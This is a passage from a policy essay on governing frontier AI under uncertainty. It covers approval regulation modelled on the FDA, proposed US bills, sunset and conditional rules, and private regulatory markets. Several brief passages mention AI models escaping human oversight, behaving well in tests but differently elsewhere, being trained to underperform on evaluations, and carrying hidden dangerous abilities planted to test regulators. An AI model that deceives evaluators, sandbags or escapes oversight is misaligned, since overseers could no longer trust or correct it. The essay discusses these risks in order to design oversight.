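Some American politicians want to go much further. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders unveiled a bill that would permanently ban artificial superintelligence, usually understood as AI far beyond human ability in almost every field. The bill would also create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). According to Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, companies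 would need a permit to work on "advanced" AI, and the head of the department would decide what counts as advanced and could move the threshold as the technology changed. The department would also have complete access to companies' data centres and other infrastructure, and the worst offenders could spend 20 years in prison.

A ban of this kind requires little knowledge about any individual model, only confidence that the whole class of systems is too dangerous to build. But the permits would give an official the kind of discretion that Hayek ruled out. Supporters can answer that a threshold written into law would soon be in the wrong place, since nobody knows which systems will turn out to be dangerous.

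Others would let development continue but make companies justify each model. In a letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI (2026), and other campaign groups asked for binding government safety standards and mandatory independent audits. Citing recent incidents in which models had escaped human oversight, they also asked for more scrutiny of models before both internal use and release. The think tank Third Way proposes in *Check Before Launch* that someone other than the developer verify that a model has enough safeguards against catastrophic harm. It suggests either private auditors or the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that evaluates AI models.

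### How approval produces knowledge

Howell asked how anyone can learn about the risks of AI without releasing it. Drug regulators deal with a similar problem by making companies investigate the risks before a drug is sold. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Carpenter and Ezell examine whether the method of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would suit frontier models. Under this method, which they call approval regulation, a company must test its product before taking a further step, such as selling it, and the regulator uses the results to decide whether to allow that step.

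Approval regulation combines two common kinds of rules: those that require tests and those that keep products off the market. A company cannot sell a drug without the regulator's consent, so it runs the tests the way the regulator wants. The regulator usually demands more evidence than the company would need to convince itself, so the company does more testing than it otherwise would. Most of the system's cost comes from these experiments, not the official decision. Drug companies also make most of their money from their newest products, partly because of patents, and they know they will have to apply again. Even a very profitable company therefore has reason to stay on good terms with the regulator.

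Hayek saw competition as a way to discover facts that would otherwise stay unknown. Requiring approval before release can also uncover facts, including those that competition gives nobody much reason to look for. A company gains little by learning that its product harms people who are not its customers, and it may lose a lot if it has to record the finding. Barring it from selling the product until it has checked for such harms gives it a strong reason to check.

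In the United States, a drug company tests a new molecule on animals and then, with the FDA's permission, on people. Phase I trials check for basic toxicity, and Phases II and III examine safety and effectiveness in patients. The FDA sees the trials and their results at roughly the same time as the company, though in less detail. The company then submits an enormous file of evidence, which the FDA uses to decide whether to approve the drug. After approving a drug, the agency can order further trials, collect reports of side effects, change the label or take the drug off the market.

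The United States took most of a century to build this system. A 1906 law let the federal government inspect medicines already on sale and remove them, but not stop most of them from reaching the market. The government began reviewing drugs before sale in the 1930s, and in 1962 Congress required proof that a drug works. Carpenter and Ezell attribute these changes to particular crises combined with progress in pharmacology, statistics and clinical trial design. As scientists' methods improved, regulators learned what evidence to require.

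### What carries over from medicines to AI

Some features of the drug industry that help the FDA are also present in frontier AI. The leading developers are few and well known. Training a frontier model takes so much computing power that the companies supplying it could notice a large training run even if the developer did not disclose it. Developers also release new models regularly, so, like drug companies, they would have to think about their next application. Carpenter and Ezell warn that cheaper training methods could let many small organisations enter the field, and that developers could move to countries with looser rules.

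Developers and their customers keep changing AI models, by training them further or connecting them to new tools, and each change can alter the risks. A drug is the same molecule in the trial and in the pharmacy, so doctors can pool evidence from thousands of patients. An AI regulator would have to decide which changes need fresh approval and how far evidence about one version applies to another. The businesses that adapt a model often lack the expertise and inside information to test it properly.

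Drug regulators also have a good idea of what they are looking for. They know that many medicines strain the liver, can measure the damage, and have decades of statistics on how often it happens and how serious it becomes. In theory an infinite number of things could go wrong with a drug, but in practice the list is manageable. There is no comparable list for AI. Carpenter and Ezell think its dangers may involve Knightian uncertainty, including harms that nobody has yet imagined. Red-teaming is biased towards what the testers have already thought of. Financial regulators had the same trouble with stress tests, which check whether an institution would survive a crisis. The tests that institutions went through before 2008 did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

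A successful drug trial is useful because later patients will probably respond in much the same way. Tests of AI models predict ordinary use less reliably. A model may have seen the test questions during training, which makes it look more capable than it is. Training may also teach it to behave well in tests and differently elsewhere, whereas a patient's liver reacts to a drug the same way inside and outside a trial.

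Timing is a further difficulty. A failed drug can sit on a shelf without doing much harm, but someone could steal an unreleased model, and some of the incidents that worry ARI happened before release. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether developers should need approval before a large training run. That would address dangers inside the company, but the regulator would have to decide before there was a finished model to test. Earlier approval produces less evidence and relies more on the forecasts that advocates of precaution say nobody can make.

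The FDA has also had trouble getting companies to finish research once their drugs are on sale. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, whose makers had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do follow-up studies five years later. A regulator has the most power to demand evidence before it approves a product, which is an argument for requiring approval before release rather than relying on reports afterwards.

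Carpenter and Ezell conclude that the conditions for approving frontier models may not exist yet but could develop. In the meantime, regulators would learn which tests are informative through lighter measures such as registration and incident reporting. They admit that under this gradual approach, the most severe harms could arrive before regulators finish learning and might be hard to recover from.

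### The MONITOR Act

The MONITOR Act, now before Congress, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Adam Schiff, a Democratic senator from California, introduced the bill on 3 December 2026, according to a news release carried by Targeted News Service. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describe it as a full licensing regime. A new regulator in the Commerce Department would set up the evaluation system, and independent verification organisations would do the testing instead of the government. States could keep stricter laws of their own.

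Hashim and colleagues compare it with two other proposals, which would also give the government power to block dangerous models. The FRONTIER Act is less prescriptive and has no binding federal safety standards. A draft of the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before internal use and before release. Hashim and colleagues consider this draft the strongest of the three, though most of its measures would not start for 18 months.

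Some months earlier, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) argued that Congress should act because AI was disrupting the economy, national security and daily life "more rapidly than even AI labs themselves believed possible". Depp uses the same lack of foresight as a reason for Congress to stay out.

As of early December 2026, the MONITOR Act is not law. The current Congress ends in early January, so unless both chambers pass the bill before then, Schiff will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress, which Democrats will control.

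The federal government already has some say over releases. Under Executive Order 14409, the White House runs an officially voluntary review of frontier models before release. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and in July the administration cleared it for a broad launch. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, treats this as government approval in all but name. In August, Schiff and four other Democratic senators complained to the administration in a letter, asking what process and standards officials use (Office of Senator Gillibrand, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026). In a release, the Office of Senator Warner (2026) criticised the "opaque standards" for judging a model's risk to national security. A licensing law could at least require officials to publish whatever standards they use.

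### Knowing what to test for

An approver that doesn't know what to test for can do harm in two ways. It may pass a dangerous model that did well on the wrong tests, and the approval will reassure people who would otherwise have been careful. Or it may refuse everything, because no applicant can prove that a general-purpose system is safe in every use. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) raises this problem in its comments on OpenAI's blueprint for federal rules, pointing out that the blueprint's most important requirements, including evaluations for severe risks and third-party audits, rely on methods that do not exist yet.

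Part of the reply is that ignorance about AI is uneven. Nobody can list every danger, but officials can name several that would be catastrophic, such as help with biological weapons or with attacks on the power grid, and can ask for the best available tests of those. A licence would then mean only that the model had passed those tests, and the law would have to make clear that this is much less than proof of safety. Developers can meet a demand for specified tests, but requiring them to prove safety would amount to a ban.

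Supporters can also point out that Congress gave the FDA a veto over new drugs without waiting for modern clinical trials, and that the FDA's demands helped spread better methods. But scientists outside the agency, especially in cancer research, developed many of the methods it came to rely on, so a veto alone would probably not have been enough.

A regulator could also require release in stages, like the phases of a drug trial. It could let a developer offer a model to a few hundred organisations, look at what happened, and then allow wider access, as the government did informally with GPT-5.6. This would reveal some dangers that laboratory tests miss and limit the damage in the meantime. It would be less useful against harms that appear only when millions of people use a model or when a user has unusual intentions, since a small group of trusted partners is unlikely to include such a user.

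### The risks of delay

Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, argues that precaution ignores the risks of delay. Keeping a new medicine off the market protects patients from its side effects, but other patients may die for lack of it. A principle that forbids any step that might do serious harm would therefore forbid both approving the medicine and refusing it, leaving the regulator without guidance. The same problem arises with an AI model that could help criminals break into computer systems but could also help defenders find the weaknesses first.

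Sunstein accepts some precaution. Carpenter and Ezell cite him as saying that regulators must account for Knightian uncertainty, and as warning that a horrific imagined outcome does not by itself justify the most restrictive response. They add that anyone who imagines the worst case should also consider how people would respond to it.

This objection defeats precaution as a general rule, but it is weaker against the narrower argument of Kolt and colleagues, who compare regulating early with waiting and claim that in some cases waiting does far more harm. Delaying a release also often only postpones its benefits, while a catastrophe may be permanent. Delay can still harm a patient who needs a treatment this year, so whether it does more good than harm depends on how quickly people can detect and correct a mistake after release.

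A law can also tell the approver to count the benefits. The July 2026 text of the *FRONTIER Act* (Office of Representative Trahan, 2026), which its sponsor has since revised, defined acceptable protection against catastrophe as enough to make a model's anticipated benefits outweigh the risk. This answers Sunstein's point but brings back Dickinson's doubt that officials can know what people would gain from a technology. An approver could avoid some of this problem by following the approach of drug law before 1962, when companies did not have to prove that their medicines worked. It would check for a few catastrophic dangers and leave customers to judge whether the model was useful. But it would still have to decide how much risk is too much, and it can't do that without some idea of what people would lose by waiting.

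## The case for rules built to be revised

An official who doesn't know today what people would lose by waiting may know in two years. Some legal scholars therefore think ignorance should change how officials write a rule, not whether they write one. Lynne Kiesling and Yoon-Ho Alex Lee, both of Northwestern University, make this case in the 2026 Notice & Comment post that treats public comment as a partial answer to Hayek. They want agencies to act on their best judgement, but to design each rule so that the agency can learn from the results and change course.

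### Acting without certainty

Kiesling and Lee find two knowledge problems in Hayek, one of dispersed knowledge and one of undiscovered knowledge. In *Beyond APA Section 553*, Lee (2023) calls the first a problem of space and the second a problem of time. Public comment helps only with dispersed knowledge.

Much of what an agency learns after making a rule is how people respond to it. Lee compares a regulator to a chess player choosing an opening move. Both players know the rules and what the other wants, but neither can work out the move's value because it depends on a long series of replies. Sensible players make a reasonable move and then look at the board again. Financial firms respond to new regulations by looking for ways around them, and AI companies will presumably do the same.

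Kiesling and Lee deny that this is an excuse for timidity, since an agency that waited for certainty would never act. They also think the unelected officials who write regulations earn their legitimacy by staying open to being wrong, not by getting a rule right the first time. Hayek gives them some support. In a 1965 essay that Lee quotes, he hoped for "a slow experimental process of gradual improvement" in society's general rules. But he was not asking for more regulation, and his emphasis on slow change makes the idea awkward to apply to AI.

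### What each tool teaches

The simplest tool is retrospective review, in which an agency checks whether an old rule worked. The agency learns the rule's costs and effects only if it does the review, usually years later. American law already requires periodic reviews of rules that heavily burden small businesses. Lee cites a 2006 study which found that agencies often ignored this duty and rarely acted on the reviews they did, though more recent findings are more favorable. An agency that has spent years on a rule is reluctant to reopen it, and the staff who administer it may worry about their jobs.

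A sunset clause makes a rule harder to neglect, because the rule expires on a set date, perhaps after two or three years, unless the agency adopts it again. Officials therefore have to review what companies' experience has shown. In 2009, for example, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, let its head of enforcement open formal investigations without asking the commissioners. It limited the change to one year, then made it permanent.

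The invented figures used earlier for the value of waiting can also illustrate the value of a sunset clause. In that example, a permanent rule cost 10 units and had an even chance of preventing 30 units of damage, for an average gain of 5. Suppose instead that the rule expires after a year, the first year accounts for 2 of the 10 units, and the government renews the rule only if the technology has proved dangerous. The rule then gains 20 units if the technology is dangerous and loses 2 if it is safe, for an average gain of 9.

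That result assumes that a year under the rule reveals the truth, which it may not. Before a rule sunsets, officials learn a lot about what compliance costs but much less about the rule's benefits, because it applies to everyone, leaving no comparison group. If no disaster happens, they may not be able to tell whether the rule prevented one or there was nothing to prevent.

Pilot programmes supply the missing comparison. For decades, the SEC's "uptick" rule stopped traders from betting against a stock at successively lower prices as it fell. In 2004, the SEC suspended the rule for some stocks and kept it for the rest. The New York Stock Exchange had opposed the experiment, fearing volatility, but the data helped change its mind, and the SEC abolished the rule in 2007. A rule's supporters and opponents can therefore learn from a good pilot along with the agency, in this case within three years.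 But this pilot ran in fairly calm years, so it offered little evidence of how markets behave in a panic. In 2010, after the financial crisis, the SEC brought back a narrower version of the rule for stocks that fall more than 10 per cent in a day.

An AI regulator would struggle to copy this design, because there are thousands of stocks but only a handful of frontier developers. The courts are another obstacle. In 2020, a federal appeals court struck down an SEC pilot on stock exchange fees, objecting to rules "adopted in search of regulatory problems to solve". Lee notes that the court left room for pilots aimed at a problem the agency has already identified. But the purpose of an AI pilot would often be to find out whether there is a problem, so Congress would probably have to authorise one expressly. Spitzer and Talley, in *On Experimentation and Real Options in Financial Regulation* (2014),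 argue that courts have no principled reason to dismiss the value of what agencies learn from provisional rules.

In a regulatory sandbox, a few companies test products under supervision while the regulator relaxes some requirements. According to *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes* (2025), Britain's financial regulator introduced the first in 2016, and more than 70 jurisdictions had followed by the early 2020s. Utah has one for AI. According to MultiState's *AI Policy Overview Utah*, developers sign agreements that give them temporary legal protection for tests of limited scope, and the office that runs the program also recommends legal changes to the legislature. Sandboxes are one of the faster tools because the company and the regulator both learn while the trial is still running. But they mostly learn whether an existing rule is too strict. Where few binding rules apply to frontier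 models, the regulator has little to relax. The companies that volunteer for supervision also may not be the ones to worry about.

A contingent-effectiveness clause lets regulators adopt a rule now but makes its force depend on a later event. In 1984, the US Department of Transportation ordered carmakers to fit airbags or automatic seat belts by 1989, unless states containing two-thirds of the population had passed laws requiring people to wear seat belts by then. Everyone could follow the count as it changed. However, such a clause can only attach a legal duty to a fact that somebody is already measuring, so its drafters must know in advance which fact to watch.

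The quickest tool on Lee's list, and the closest to Hayek's thinking, is for an agency to announce a proposed rule and see how the share prices of the affected companies move. Within days, the agency would learn what investors expected the rule to do to those companies. Share prices leave out harm to everybody else, so the method is least useful for the externalities that give governments their best reason to regulate AI.

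### Building capacity before rules

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) of the Institute for Law & AI apply similar reasoning to a government's staff and powers. They start by assuming that AI may bring a change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution within ten years, and that nobody knows what such systems will be able to do or how best to govern them. They also assume that a technology with such military importance will need some government oversight, and that building the capacity for it takes years, so a government that starts once the danger is obvious will probably start too late.

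One proposed strategy is for governments to avoid heavy regulation for now while preparing to regulate well. They would collect information through company reports, audits and whistleblower protections. The United States would give CAISI, its testing body, a statutory basis, a wider mandate and more money; Britain's equivalent receives about ten times as much funding. Other proposals include a reserve of private experts for officials to call on in an emergency, and detailed security standards for AI companies. Security matters because a government cannot usefully delay the release of a model that a foreign state has already stolen.

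Winter and Bullock think these measures impose a small burden compared with binding rules. They estimate that a reporting rule proposed by the Biden administration would have required about five companies to each send one email every few months. If progress in AI stalls, taxpayers will have paid for some experts who had little to do. By contrast, an early binding rule aimed at the wrong danger may hold back useful products, and it tends to stay in place. Their example is a 1992 American home audio taping law, which the personal computer made mostly obsolete almost immediately.

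The comparison is persuasive for reports and testing staff. Their further claim is harder to accept. They argue that governments should spend an "almost unlimited" amount of money on keeping options open, because the stakes are so large that even a 5 per cent chance of helping would justify the expense. But the same reasoning would justify nearly any AI programme, and it doesn't help governments choose between two of them. Skilled testers are also scarce, regardless of the budget.

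Depp's fear that limited oversight will grow into control applies here too. Winter and Bullock call it the objection that a government with a hammer will start seeing nails. They answer that elected politicians must supervise the agencies, and that powers to gather information and hire people offer little scope for abuse. They deliberately leave out wider emergency powers, citing the Department of War's dispute with Anthropic. They think the government misused such powers there to punish a company over a contract negotiation. Bullock (2026) adds that companies may welcome a competent regulator if the public suddenly demands action. He admits that people may not agree on when AI has become advanced enough to need regulating, and the strategy depends on someone recognising that moment.

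### A worked example

Lawmakers can settle part of that question beforehand with what Winter and Bullock call if-then commitments, which work like the airbag rule. Suppose Congress had worried in 2024 about models that can break into computer systems, but didn't know whether they would arrive in one year or twenty. It could have passed the following hypothetical law.

A government laboratory tests every new frontier model before release. The rule requires nothing more unless a model, working without human help, finds at least ten serious and previously unknown flaws in a set of widely used programs. For the first 60 days, the developer of any such model must offer it only to organisations that maintain important software, so that they can fix flaws before attackers look for them.

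Winter and Bullock mention that by April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of such flaws, many of them critical. They think it would probably have been legal to release a model like that to everyone without warning. The hypothetical law would have put little burden on developers for about two years and then taken effect, without anyone having to forecast the date.

The 60-day rule would expire two years after the trigger unless the agency renewed it. Until then, the agency would record how many flaws maintainers fixed within the 60 days, how many of the unfixed flaws attackers later exploited, and how soon equally capable models became free to download. If maintainers were still fixing flaws quickly on day 60 and attackers were exploiting the remainder, the agency would have grounds to lengthen the delay. If a model that found the same flaws became free to download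 within a week, the delay would protect almost nobody and the rule should lapse. The law would have to set these tests in advance, because otherwise each side would interpret the results in its own favor.

Lee cites Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. A developer could train its model to do badly on the test programs, so the laboratory would have to keep them secret and change them often. A greater weakness is that somebody had to think of this danger before a rule could address it. Conditional rules work well when a government knows what a danger is but not when it will arrive. They work badly for dangers nobody has imagined, where the government can rely only on its general capacity.

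### Whether governments revise their rules

European telecommunications is the most encouraging precedent for rules that can be withdrawn when they are no longer needed. The European Union opened the industry to competition in 1998, and in 2002 it adopted rules that let regulators impose obligations only where a company had significant market power and competition was unlikely to develop by itself. Regulators had to repeat the analysis regularly and withdraw obligations that were no longer necessary. Ibáñez Colomo (2022), in *Future-Proof Regulation against the Test of Time*, reports that the list of markets presumed to need such regulation shrank from 18 in 2003 to seven in 2007, four in 2014 and two in 2020.

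But legislators set the method aside when they disliked the results. The market analysis found no company with enough power over roaming charges, the fees for using a phone abroad, to justify controlling them. The EU capped them anyway in 2007 and later abolished them. It also wrote fixed rules on how networks treat internet traffic and on what they charge each other for connecting calls. Ibáñez Colomo concludes that the main threat to adaptable regulation, however well designed, is a legislature that will not stick to it.

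American AI laws have a shorter and less encouraging record. Utah's 2024 AI Policy Act was due to expire in May 2025, but the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Revisions* (2025) moved the date to July 2027. The extension may have been wise, but repeated extensions can make a temporary law permanent.

Colorado, by contrast, revised its AI law before seeing how it worked. The law, passed in 2024, broadly covered the use of AI in decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and health care. Lawmakers promised to revise it before it took effect, but they ended the 2025 session without agreeing on any changes, as KUNC's *Colorado lawmakers leave Capitol with the clock still ticking on AI law* (2025) reported. A special session that August postponed the law from February to June 2026, according to Cooley's *State AI Laws* (2026). In May 2026, the legislature voted to repeal large parts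 of it and delay it again, as EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) describes. The law had never been in force, so legislators had learned only what companies and campaigners thought of it.

### Speed and stability

Reviews can also take too long. The SEC's pilot lasted three years and European telecoms regulators now normally repeat their analysis every five years, while AI companies release several frontier models a year. Macgillivray (2024), in *What We Don't Know About AI and What It Means for Policy*, recommends American fuel-economy standards as a template for AI regulation, because Congress set targets in 1975 without knowing whether carmakers could meet them and let them choose how. Real-world fuel economy had almost doubled by 2022. But Macgillivray acknowledges that the standards stayed flat from 1985 to 2011, a period in which AI technology would change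 fundamentally several times.

Winter and Bullock would let agencies, instead of legislatures, define which models a law covers, so that the definition could be revised faster. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading model on a base whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. An agency could have changed the threshold much faster than a legislature could pass a new bill. Winter and Bullock concede that this gives unelected officials more power, which they would limit by delegating only narrow authority.

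The faster a rule can change, the harder it is for a company to plan around it. Lee accepts that agencies should count this as a cost, but replies that the problem the rule addresses probably creates even more uncertainty. *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (2026) defends some legal uncertainty as a temporary condition for learning, provided that regulators keep aiming for legal certainty and do not use the uncertainty as an excuse for vague requirements. Having no rule is not very stable either. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Real Options Analysis Could Help Improve Regulatory Decisions* points out that an industry remains exposed to possible regulation even after a government changes the law. Conditional rules seem easier to plan around than sunset clauses, because a company can watch the condition and prepare, but can only guess how officials will vote on a renewal.

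### Learning from other states

Kiesling and Lee also value differences between states as a source of knowledge, and they use charging stations for electric cars as their example. In California, utilities build the electrical connections and private companies run the chargers. Florida let utilities build whole networks at their customers' expense, then reversed that policy in 2024 over worries about competition. Texas generally bars utilities from owning public chargers. Other states can watch all three and copy whichever works best.

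States are trying different approaches to AI as well. Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) reports that Connecticut passed a law that covers frontier developers and creates a sandbox, while New York's Senate backed independent audits of high-risk systems. But only about 3 per cent of the 210 bills counted in the Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) dealt with frontier or foundation models.

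Charging stations don't move, so Texas's policy on them mostly affects Texans. A comparison of state laws on hiring software or children's chatbots could work similarly. But a criminal in one state can use a model developed in another to attack a hospital in a third, and, as ICLE argues, a strict law in one state may change the model everyone uses. Comparing rates of harm across states would then do little to show whose law was better. States could still learn from each other what compliance costs and whether a small agency can make sense of the reports it receives.

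Winter and Bullock agree that regulating frontier models should mainly be a federal job, but they want Congress to override state laws only after it has decided what should replace them. In 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. Winter and Bullock objected that Congress passes so few laws (27 in 2023) that it would be unlikely to reverse such a ban or soon follow it with substantial rules of its own.

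## The case for competing private regulators

States are poorly suited to experimenting with frontier AI regulation, but competing private regulators could try different methods within one country, and companies could switch regulators without waiting for a new law. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) sets out the best-known plan for such a system, which they first proposed in 2019. Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark co-founded and works for Anthropic, a company the plan would regulate.

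Hadfield and Clark think governments lack the technical skill to turn broad laws into detailed requirements for AI. Most governments have therefore left the details to private standards bodies. This worked well for screw threads and steam boilers, where people agreed on the goal. But an AI standard may have to define unfair discrimination, and they don't think engineers have the authority to decide that for everyone else.

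### How a regulatory market works

In a regulatory market, the government decides what outcome it wants. The outcome can be a number, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, or a principle, such as public confidence in road safety. The government then licenses several private regulators, which may be businesses or nonprofits, after checking that their methods can achieve the outcome. Every company the law covers must buy the services of one of these regulators.

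The private regulator can write rules, inspect its clients and fine them. Hadfield and Clark hope it will also invent new tools. A regulator of self-driving cars might collect data from its clients' vehicles and use machine learning to spot driving habits that lead to accidents.

Companies can change regulators, so regulators have to compete on cost and efficiency. The licence sets the same standard of public protection for all of them, so they are not supposed to compete on that. The government checks their results, for instance by sampling a bank's transactions for money laundering or by comparing the accident rates of different regulators' clients. If a regulator falls short, the government can attach conditions to its licence, suspend it or revoke it. Officials would supervise perhaps five or ten regulators instead of a thousand companies.

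For frontier models, Hadfield and Clark use the example of biological weapons. The government would set a date by which every developer must hire a licensed red-teaming company. A panel of experts would license companies whose tests justify "high confidence" that a model does not help terrorists make certain toxins. The panel would decide what counts as high confidence, and could replace this general standard with more specific requirements as it learned from the companies' work.

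### Hayek's argument for regulation

Hadfield and Clark, like defenders of regulatory restraint, accept that officials don't know how best to oversee AI, but they want to use a market to find out. Their plan applies Hayek's idea of competition as a discovery procedure to oversight. Private regulators would try different methods, and those with poor methods would lose their clients or their licences.

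Hadfield and Clark give an example with seven regulators of facial recognition software. Three check whether the training data represents the whole population, three run statistical tests on the software's results, and one asks a panel of people, like a jury, to judge whether the software treats different groups fairly. Each country licenses the regulators it trusts. A company that wants to sell in several countries can look for one regulator that all of them accept, so the countries don't have to agree on a common standard.

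The plan also makes use of dispersed knowledge. Engineers who have built AI systems know things about them that officials do not, and a market for oversight would let them profit from that knowledge by starting a regulator. Some of it may be tacit, but they would take it with them to the new job.

However, a regulatory market differs from Hayek's markets in who benefits from the purchase. Someone who buys a bad pair of shoes finds out and goes to another shop. A developer that buys oversight is mostly buying protection for other people, so it has little reason to pay for more than the government demands. Competition will find cheaper ways to satisfy the government, but these will provide good oversight only if the government can tell good oversight from bad. Judging methods is still easier than inventing them, just as judging a bridge design is easier than producing one. Hadfield and Clark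 admit that the government would need its own technical experts.

The government also has to choose the outcomes, and Dickinson would doubt that it knows enough about what people want. Hadfield and Clark see this as a choice about values that elected governments should make because they answer to the public.

### Ball's voluntary version

Dean Ball, who expects neural networks to remain partly unexplained, proposes a voluntary system of private regulation in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He names Hadfield and Clark's proposal as one of his main inspirations. Under his plan, a government commission would license private bodies that have technical expertise and are independent of the industry. A developer that joined would have to meet one body's safety and security standards and pass an annual audit.

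In return, nobody could bring a tort claim (a civil suit for wrongful injury) against the developer for harm that users cause by misusing its models. If a criminal used a certified model to commit fraud, the victims could sue the criminal but not the developer. Ball compares this to the telephone network, because victims of telephone fraud cannot sue the phone company. The protection would not apply if the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or if the harm came from the developer's own use of a model, as when a model escapes during testing and starts defrauding people.

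Ball sees competition at two levels. The private bodies compete with each other, and the whole scheme competes with ordinary liability law, because developers can choose to stay under that law instead. He calls this a kind of market test, but only developers take part in it, so it would mainly show which system suits them. Possible victims would have no say in the choice, even though they would lose a right to sue. Ball is open to weaker protection for developers, such as a limit that would leave them liable for disasters causing more than $500 million in damage. That limit would keep the threat of a lawsuit for the worst harms, which are also the ones a private body's record gives the least evidence about.

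Ball's commission would at first license private regulators on their technical ability. Lawmakers could add targets for results later, such as a maximum number of harmful incidents, once they had data from real use. This is realistic about how little anyone knows now, but at first the commission would have to judge the regulators mainly by their methods.

### Private regulators in legislation

California's SB 813 started out close to Ball's design. BillTrack50's *CA SB813* describes a 2025 version in which the state's attorney general would have designated private organisations, for renewable three-year terms, to certify AI models. Companies could have volunteered for certification in exchange for some protection from lawsuits, according to Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025). Fathom, a nonprofit where Ball was a fellow, backed the bill, which stalled that year.

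By the summer of 2026, SB 813 included a seven-member commission, absent from the final version, that would write safety standards for AI across the whole economy. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could have the expertise to do this for health care, finance, transport and every other field. This local-knowledge argument appears in the bill analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 813* (2026).

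Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. Under the final text, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, a state agency has until January 2028 to decide how to designate "independent verification organizations". Applicants propose their own tests and methods, and once designated they must send the state a summary of them every year. That leaves room for the kind of experiment Hadfield and Clark want. But developers don't have to hire a verifier, and those that do get no immunity. A court can treat the audit only as evidence that is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The law therefore lacks both the compulsory customers of a regulatory market and the reward Ball offers for joining. Developers may still hire a verifier to improve their reputation or to have evidence to show a jury.

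Newsom signed a companion bill, AB 1405, on the same day. It creates a register of AI auditors by January 2029 and bars anyone not on it from conducting certain audits. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that OpenAI supported both bills. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because national and international standards were still developing.

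Other states have been more tentative. In April 2026, Virginia passed a law requiring a state commission to study independent verification, and the next month Connecticut's legislature approved a voluntary pilot programme (Fathom, 2026). Illinois requires the largest developers to have yearly audits, and a new California bill, the Assure Act, would place outside auditors in major AI companies (Washenko, 2026).

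The closest American proposal to a regulatory market is a federal discussion draft from June 2026 called the Great American AI Act. As the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes it, large developers would have to hire a licensed verification organisation twice a year, and a federal centre could revoke the organisation's licence. The verifiers would check whether developers were obeying the Act and whether the developers' own safety plans were adequate. They would be more like auditors than like Hadfield and Clark's regulators, who would set requirements themselves.

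Few organisations are ready to do this work. In a letter opposing AB 1405, several trade groups called the AI auditing industry "virtually non-existent". Hadfield and Clark expect licensing to attract investors because it guarantees customers, but California's law is voluntary and so does not guarantee any.

### Clean records and rare disasters

Competition improves oversight only if someone can tell which regulators do it well. A regulator's record is almost no help in judging how well it prevents rare catastrophes.

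Suppose that each year a careless regulator's clients have a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster, and a careful regulator's clients have a 0.1 per cent chance. The careless regulator has about a 90 per cent chance (0.99^10) of going ten years without a disaster, and the careful one has about a 99 per cent chance. If an official starts out thinking a regulator is equally likely to be careful or careless, ten years without a disaster should raise the official's estimate of the probability that it is careful from 50 per cent to about 52 per cent.

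A market of private regulators can be unsafe even when nearly all of them have clean records. If there are ten regulators and all are careless, the chance of at least one disaster in ten years is about 63 per cent, yet on average nine of the ten will finish the decade without one. A disaster would be strong evidence against the regulator responsible, but by then the harm would have happened.

Common harms are much easier to measure. Suppose a careless banking regulator's clients let through fraudulent payments 1 per cent of the time, and a careful one's 0.1 per cent. In a sample of 1,000 payments from each, the government would expect to find about ten frauds in the first and one in the second. The rates are the same as before, but a single check is now enough to distinguish the two regulators, when decades of waiting were not. Regulatory markets should therefore work best for harms that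 are frequent and easy to count. Hadfield and Clark's examples of car accidents and money laundering fit that description much better than their example of biological weapons.

Careless oversight is also likely to cost less. If two regulators have equally clean records and one is cheaper and less intrusive, developers have good reason to choose it. Competition could then drive out the careful regulator, even if no developer wants a disaster.

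The government could instead judge regulators by tests. Hadfield and Clark suggest red-teaming, in which officials attack the systems a regulator has approved to see whether its safeguards hold. A government laboratory could also train hidden dangerous abilities into 50 small models, give the models to every regulator and count how many of the abilities each regulator found. Officials could then compare regulators within a few months, rather than wait for disaster records that might not allow a comparison even after a century. However, both methods would cover only dangers that somebody had thought of. It is also "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want, according to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026).

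### Shopping for a lenient regulator

Credit rating agencies had similar problems before the 2008 financial crisis. The agencies estimate how likely borrowers are to repay, and bond issuers usually choose the agency and pay for the rating. An issuer that expected a poor rating from one agency could try another. The agencies gave their highest ratings to many investments based on risky mortgages, and this looked reasonable until American house prices fell. As in the example of the careless regulator, years without a disaster were little evidence that the agencies had done their work well.

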